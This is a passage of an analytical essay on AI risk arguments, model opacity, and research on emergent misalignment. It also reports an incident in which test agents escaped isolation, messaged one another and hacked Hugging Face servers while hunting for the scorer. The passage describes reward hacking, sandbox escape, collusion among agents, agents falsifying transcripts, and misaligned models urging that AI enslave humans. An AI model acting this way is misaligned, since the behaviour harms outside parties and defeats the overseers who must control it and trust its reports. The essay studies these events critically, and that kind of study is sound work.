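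The chess example therefore supports the claim that if an AI were far more capable than people, had enough to work with, and had goals that conflicted with our survival, we should expect to lose even if we couldn't say how. But it gives us little reason to think that all these conditions will hold. A review of the book in Lawfare calls its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. Chess helps with only one of them, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat us. The other two are how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

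### Stories that nothing could refute

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published it on the website of their company, Mechanize, and they have a stake in the dispute because the company's critics say its work will destroy the world. They think a theory about how AI systems acquire goals should make testable predictions about the systems we already have, though they don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easy it would be to get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had always been compatible with this.

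If that is fair, the theory also does badly by Deutsch's standard, because an explanation that fits whatever happens is easy to vary. But it does make claims that people can criticise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring and produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every part of an artificial network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will very probably come to think it is immoral to lend money at interest if everyone around her thinks so.

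Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour tells us little about a system's goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that we could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence of a plot we rightly ignore the second possibility.

A colleague's gift of cookies doesn't alone show that she is generous, because a poisoner would bring them too. We trust her because we know that hardly any colleagues poison people, even when they could. We have no similar record of AI systems that could have seized power and chose not to. MIRI makes a related point about testing. Giving a politician power in a board game while he knows you are watching won't show you whether he would abuse real power.

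One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that logical arguments count as evidence too, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite misbehaviour by existing systems, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that bad people behave this way, so it is better evidence of human motives than of alien ones. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence with human motives could also be dangerous.

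Barnett and colleagues are right that a good explanation of a distant event normally implies something about earlier ones. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the earth in ten years can also say where it should be next month. MIRI makes some predictions like this. It expects AI systems to pursue goals more stubbornly as they get better at long tasks, and to become better at deceiving the people who test them. If systems got much better at long tasks without becoming more stubborn, that would be evidence against the second step of MIRI's argument. But a full test of the claim that a superintelligence would defeat us would risk causing the disaster.

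### Asking how exactly it would happen

Other critics ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone. MIRI mentions several ways it might happen, including engineered microorganisms and machines that copy themselves until their waste heat makes the earth uninhabitable. But each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to be true. If a story has five steps and each has an even chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a 1 in 32 chance of coming true, or about 3%. A forecaster who leaves out details so that her story won't be called far-fetched can expect to be told that she has no mechanism.

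A forecaster might reply that many different stories could end in the same harm. If there were 20 independent stories, each with a 1 in 32 chance of coming true, the chance that at least one would come true would be 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. But the stories probably aren't independent. They may all require that the AI first escape its developers' control without anyone noticing, and if that is very unlikely, adding more stories hardly raises the chance of harm. Even if the forecaster can't say which story will come true, we can reasonably ask her which steps they share.

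To defend ourselves, we also need to know how the harm could happen. If the most likely pathway involves engineered microorganisms, governments can watch laboratories more closely. A forecast with no details might persuade them that they are in danger without giving them any idea where to look.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

So far it has been the person predicting a disaster who has to defend her reasoning. But people who say that something is safe can make mistakes too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a catastrophe, the result is really its chance *if* her argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

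P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a safety report gives a 1 in 10^12 chance that an experiment will destroy the earth. The argument looks excellent, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, we think the chance of disaster is 1 in 10^6. The case where the argument is right adds 10^−12 × 0.999, or about 10^−12, to the overall chance of disaster. The case where it is wrong adds 10^−6 × 10^−3 = 10^−9. The total is about 1 in 10^9, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

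Ord and colleagues were considering particle accelerators. Some people feared that one might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the moon or the stars. An influential analysis of one accelerator put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%.

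The safety case for that accelerator turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the earth having survived so far, but if the earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years. They corrected for the flaw and concluded that the risk was below 1 in 10^12 per year.

Experts make mistakes even when they know that lives are at stake. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He was wrong because he did not know that radioactive decay was heating the planet, and he could not have discovered this by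 checking his arithmetic.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts deciding whether an experiment may go ahead. One physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. To believe a number that small, a judge would have to trust the physicist's reasoning more than it is sensible to trust anyone's.

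### The hardest number to estimate

The obvious objection is that the risk if the safety argument is wrong needs support too. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If a student makes an arithmetical error in showing that a bridge will hold, the bridge will most likely hold anyway. With the other numbers unchanged, the answer depends almost entirely on what we choose here:

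| Risk if the argument is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^12 |
| 1 in 10^6 | about 1 in 10^9 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Ord and colleagues agree that the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong is the hardest number to estimate, but they argue that even a fairly low value would be too high for the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose for illustration that we would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk in that case would have to be below 0.15%, and they think it would be bold to assume this without further argument. A critic can reply that it is just as bold to assume the risk is higher, since not knowing a number is no reason to think it is large.

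Someone might also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer, but it gives mechanisms an important role. The collider differs from the pencil because somebody has described a way it might destroy the earth. The description can be rough and improbable, but without one we have no reason to think an action is riskier than its opposite.

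The formula also lowers very confident predictions of disaster. Suppose the risk of extinction is 95% if MIRI's argument is sound, and we would put it at 5% if the argument contains a serious mistake, which we think is 60% likely. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.41. In this invented example, a person can think MIRI is probably wrong and still be very worried.

### Acting before the explanation arrives

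Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals on its rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly 1 in 10 million.

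This invites Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet by threatening a disaster so huge that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Price replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that experts give an AI disaster a probability that is far from tiny. Deutsch would answer that a number doesn't become knowledge because an expert states it. But Price needs only the weaker claim that those who dismiss the danger can't be nearly certain they are right.

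At the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted a principle for dealing with threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats. The principle doesn't require governments to act on a threat that nobody has any reason to believe in, or to act at any cost.

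Critics of the precautionary principle complain that it sets no standard for how much evidence makes something a threat. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that stronger versions, which would ban anything that might be seriously harmful, defeat themselves because the ban might be seriously harmful too. Frances Kelsey's caution kept thalidomide off the American market, but patients can die waiting for a drug that works if regulators treat it with the same caution.

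Deutsch has a similar worry about slowing down research. Bostrom compares inventions to beads that we draw from an urn and can't put back. Most are white, but a black one would destroy civilisation, so he thinks we may need drastic precautions. Deutsch objects that each white bead reduces the number of black ones, because what we learn helps protect us from dangers we haven't thought of yet. The astronomer Carl Sagan opposed developing the technology to deflect asteroids because someone might use it to steer one towards the earth. Deutsch thinks we should develop it faster. Sagan and Deutsch can each describe the disaster they fear, so we can at least compare how likely the two disasters are.

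An explanation can also make a much less drastic precaution possible. If the engineer knows only that the bridge will fall, the city has to close it, but if she finds that a cable is rusting, the city can replace the cable. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, which is like closing the bridge. Barnett and colleagues would keep it open and repair each fault as it appears, which is sensible only if the faults appear before the bridge falls.

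## AI failures that no one has explained

When a large AI system fails, its engineers can usually see what it did, but they may not be able to find a specific faulty part, such as a rusting cable in a bridge, that they could repair.

Most such systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding a huge number of stored values called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, over and over, so that the outputs score better on some measure. Even a fairly small language model may have eight billion weights. Its engineers can look up every one of them and repeat every step of the calculation that produced an answer, whereas doctors in 1961 couldn't see what thalidomide did inside an embryo. People still don't understand the answer, because a list of several billion multiplications doesn't explain why the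 model gave that answer and not another.

Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a machine-learning system will typically be opaque even to an expert, who doesn't know how it picked out a pattern or even what the pattern is. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice, when a system is too big for anyone to work through, from opacity in principle, when no human is in a position to understand it. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their claim about opacity in principle may be too strong, since researchers have begun to find some order inside these systems.

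This research is called interpretability. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. Then they strengthen or weaken the feature, which they call steering, and see how the model's answers change. By the summer of 2026, researchers could find features that changed a model's behaviour in a predictable direction, but they still had trouble explaining how training had produced that behaviour.

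### Insecure code and malicious advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When a question called for philosophical reflection, the retrained model answered that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

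They also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second comparison is more revealing because it suggests that flawed code alone doesn't make a model malicious, and that the reason for writing the code also matters.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other material. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They trained another model by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it examples of wrong answers. A reward carries much less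 information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training was drawing on something the model already contained.

### The villain in the model

To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training.

1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured how active each feature was while the models answered questions that might bring out malice.
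2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.
4. They looked at the texts that activated those ten.

The most powerful feature seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the retrained models. This suggests that a model learns from its original training data to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains, and that further training on bad answers makes it more likely to imitate the villains.

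*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as narrow training eroding the model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. That model had little safety training to lose, but training it on bad advice still made it broadly malicious.

The persona explanation has gaps too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in four other models, which then gave harmful answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering a single feature in one well-behaved model raised its rate of harmful answers to 62%, whereas steering randomly chosen features did almost nothing. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant had any such effect, and how much training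 had changed a feature didn't predict how well steering it worked.

They then searched a million web documents for texts that activated the important features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, although we might expect it to if stories like these had given the models their villain. The models did become misaligned when trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material. Something about the form or phrasing of the answers seems to matter, but Vetter and colleagues still describe the mechanism as "poorly understood".

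Others have found the effect uneven or fragile. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that it varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misaligned models, but found little evidence of a stable internal sign of the misalignment. The models' internal activity drifted back and forth whether they were getting better or worse. The paper suggests that the results may partly reflect quirks of the training data and of how researchers score the answers.

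### What an explanation would add

The answers in these experiments went to researchers, so they presumably harmed nobody. But suppose a chatbot with the same fault tells Leo that he can scuba dive without training, and he drowns. His death is equally bad for him whether the advice came from a villainous persona, from eroded safety training or from something nobody has thought of.

The explanation matters for predicting the next case. The effect has appeared after training on bad medical advice and, Vetter and colleagues note, even on purely aesthetic preferences. A company that doesn't know what these have in common can't tell from reading its own training material whether the material is safe. It can only train the model and test it. A partial explanation already helps a little. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes signaled misalignment before their ordinary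 tests detected any.

A repair can also work before anyone fully understands why, as Semmelweis's chlorinated lime did. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a model on just 200 harmless examples and removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But *An Emergent Mirage* reports models that went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, so a quick repair may be just as quick to undo. Someone who knew the mechanism could better judge whether to filter the training data, watch a particular feature or repeat the safety training.

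Blame depends less on whether anyone understands the mechanism. An engineer who trains a model on insecure code today and releases it without testing can't excuse herself by saying that nobody has explained the effect, any more than the doctor who skipped the chlorine in late 1848 could.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out for METR,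 an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords, similar credentials and some internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private test data to a place where anyone could read it. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

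In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them seemed to be looking instead for information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. They had the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack classified by motive. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' work for about 30, though the investigators warn that the two were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's account, published the same day as theirs, still names looking up solutions as a primary driver.

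For Hugging Face, this disagreement makes no difference to how much data it lost.

The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had found it, which OpenAI's scorer did not do. This assumption explains the attack roughly as a false belief might explain why a student breaks into a school office to change a mark that was already an A. It doesn't explain why the agents were so persistent. Many noted in writing that the attack was outside their task, and the assumption also doesn't explain why these agents so rarely held back.

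### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the order of events and how the agents divided up the work. They found a few agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried to. But the terms of the investigation excluded the questions whose answers would most help us understand the next incident: how the behaviour arose during training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

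The investigators' evidence also had limits. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't run the main model involved, because the company had restricted access to it. They relied on AI agents to read over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work, thought it was too charitable towards the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The original agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as anyone could tell, only in small experiments.

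OpenAI, which had more access, names four contributing patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over one another's goals. The evidence is strongest for persistence at seemingly impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. As with the two clinics in Vienna, the comparison points to a cause but doesn't show how it works.

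The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI says rewarding the cheating may have made it more likely later, and believes the communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. These explanations are plausible, but models also become more capable during training, so a model that was willing to cheat from the start might cheat more often simply because it has become better at it.

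According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes.

### Repairs that need different amounts of explanation

OpenAI is making several repairs at once, and they don't all depend on knowing why the agents behaved as they did.

| Repair | What has to be true for it to work |
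|---|---|
| Isolate the agents better | The new barriers hold, whatever the agents are trying to do |
| Monitor their written reasoning and stop dangerous runs | The reasoning reveals what an agent is about to do |
| Reward agents for stopping when a task is broken | Impossible tasks were an important cause |
| Train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | Taking orders from other agents was an important cause |

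The first repair requires the least understanding of the failure, but the agents had already got past one set of barriers. The last two might address the cause, if OpenAI has identified it correctly. In later tests, OpenAI found that giving the model the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. This is good evidence for a repair, and OpenAI got it without having to trace anything through the network. Still, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents can expect some failures even at a hundredth of the old rate.

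We also don't need to know the mechanism to expect that something similar will happen again. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. We can't infer from this whether the three companies have the same problem or different ones.

An explanation would help divide the responsibility. If the rewards in training taught the agents to cheat, the people who designed those rewards have more to answer for. If almost any capable model would have behaved this way on an impossible task, more of the responsibility falls on the people who ran the test without adequate barriers. Some responsibility is already clear. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't realise what this meant. The company's technical report, quoted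 by Axios, says that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response. OpenAI's public summary says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

### Using a system that nobody understands

None of this rules out using opaque systems. We rely on other people's judgment without being able to trace how their brains produced it, and Müller mentions the argument that we hold machines to a higher standard of explanation than people. If a system has performed well in thorough tests, its users may have better evidence about it than about many colleagues.

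Vetter and colleagues collected 240 answers from each model, and several of the well-behaved models gave no harmful answers. A model that gives one harmful answer in 80 would still have about a 5% chance of this result, (1 − 1/80)^240, if each answer is independent of the others. Such a model could pass the test by luck and then give about 12,500 harmful answers to a million questions. The test also used only eight different questions, 30 times each, and the effect varies between questions. For example, testing Betley's model only on programming would have revealed that it wrote bad code, but not what it said about enslaving people.

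Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes trusting a system's performance from trusting it morally. A weapon might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without accounting for the civilians standing next to them. He thinks that people who use opaque systems in war or medicine should see themselves as being like dog handlers, who learn what their animals can do and remain responsible for them.

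Wood and Rebera develop this into a case for responsible use based less on formal testing than on the trained judgment of people who know a system well. They think the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. A military commander should consider one only if she would otherwise have to make more decisions than she can make well, and only after looking for a more predictable system or a colleague who could take over some of the work. She should then limit where, when and for what purposes she uses it. Suppose a system wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a person checks the video before anyone acts, the mistake may waste only a few seconds, but if the system also controls a weapon, the man may die.

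The advice about limits is sensible whether or not the comparison with dogs is sound. Relying on familiarity is harder to justify. A handler may work with the same dog for years, but Wood and Rebera themselves point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. Betley's experiment shows that a little retraining can change how a model behaves on subjects the retraining didn't cover.

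### Failures that pass inspection

Testing and familiarity both depend on people recognising a failure when they see it. In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked what to do when people can't. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. Its owners watch the vault through a camera and reward the system when the diamond looks safe. The system might learn to keep thieves out, or to make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The system may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the owners don't know how to read it. If they train the system to answer questions, it might learn to give answers they would find convincing instead of true ones.

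This becomes a case of harm if we replace the diamond with a patient, Ivan. Suppose an AI system controls his anaesthetic, and its developers trained it on surgeons' ratings of how comfortable patients seemed. It has learned to keep patients still, steady their pulse and erase their memory of the operation. Ivan is in agony throughout his surgery, but the surgeons check every reading and find nothing wrong.

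*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that institutions could stop serving people without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. AI systems could gradually take over these roles, and each step might look like an improvement. If this had happened to a town a century ago, its residents might now be comfortable and well entertained but have no influence over anything important. They might know exactly how the town works and see nothing wrong with it.

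The four views agree about Ivan, whose surgeons lack a fact about him, but disagree about the residents, who have the facts about their town.

| View | Ivan's hidden pain | The town's loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Badness needs no one's understanding | Bad for him | May be bad for the residents even if nobody could ever see why |
| What is bad for someone must be something she could mind | Bad for him, because he minds it | Not bad in itself for residents who wouldn't mind it however much they knew, though it may deprive them of goods they would care about |
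| No moral truth lies beyond all recognition | Bad for him, since anyone who knew of the pain could recognise that it was bad | Bad only if more information and reflection could justify someone in thinking so |
| Being unable to understand a harm makes it worse | Bad for him, and worse if he is frightened because he can't tell what is happening | No extra distress, since nobody is puzzled, but the residents lose the chance to change things |

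A hedonist who holds the first view would add that nothing bad has happened to the residents unless they enjoy their lives less than they otherwise would.

The second view is hard to apply to the town because the change may have altered what its people care about. A resident from before the change would have been horrified by it, but her great-granddaughter, even with full information and faultless reasoning, might not mind. An ideal-advisor theory starts from the great-granddaughter's own temperament, so on that theory her indifference seems correct. A defender of the theory could object that the AI systems shaped her tastes to suit themselves. But parents and neighbours shape everyone's tastes, including those of the girl who grew up thinking she had no use for reading. The defender therefore needs a rule for which influences to discount, and it can't simply be to discount the bad ones.

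On Wright's view, the person who recognises the badness doesn't have to live in the town. Most people reading about the town today would probably say the residents have lost something important. If that judgment would survive any amount of further information and reflection, the loss is bad, even if nobody in the town ever thinks so. But if the residents' contentment would survive too, the case is like that of the farmer and the philosopher, who can't agree about the lamb.

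The hardest outcome to judge would be one that neither we nor the residents could recognise as bad, perhaps because it involved a pattern too large for a human mind to grasp. We might ask a more capable AI system to inspect it, and we could check that system's record on simpler cases. But an AI that had learned to tell people what they find convincing would also do well on every case that people can check.

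Such an AI would also complicate the claim that an outcome is bad only if some kind of thinker that really exists could understand why. Suppose no human could understand what was wrong with the pattern, but a capable enough AI could, if someone built one. The claim then implies that the pattern isn't bad for anybody until someone builds that AI. That is as hard to believe as the idea that an ancient animal's pain was bad only because humans later evolved.
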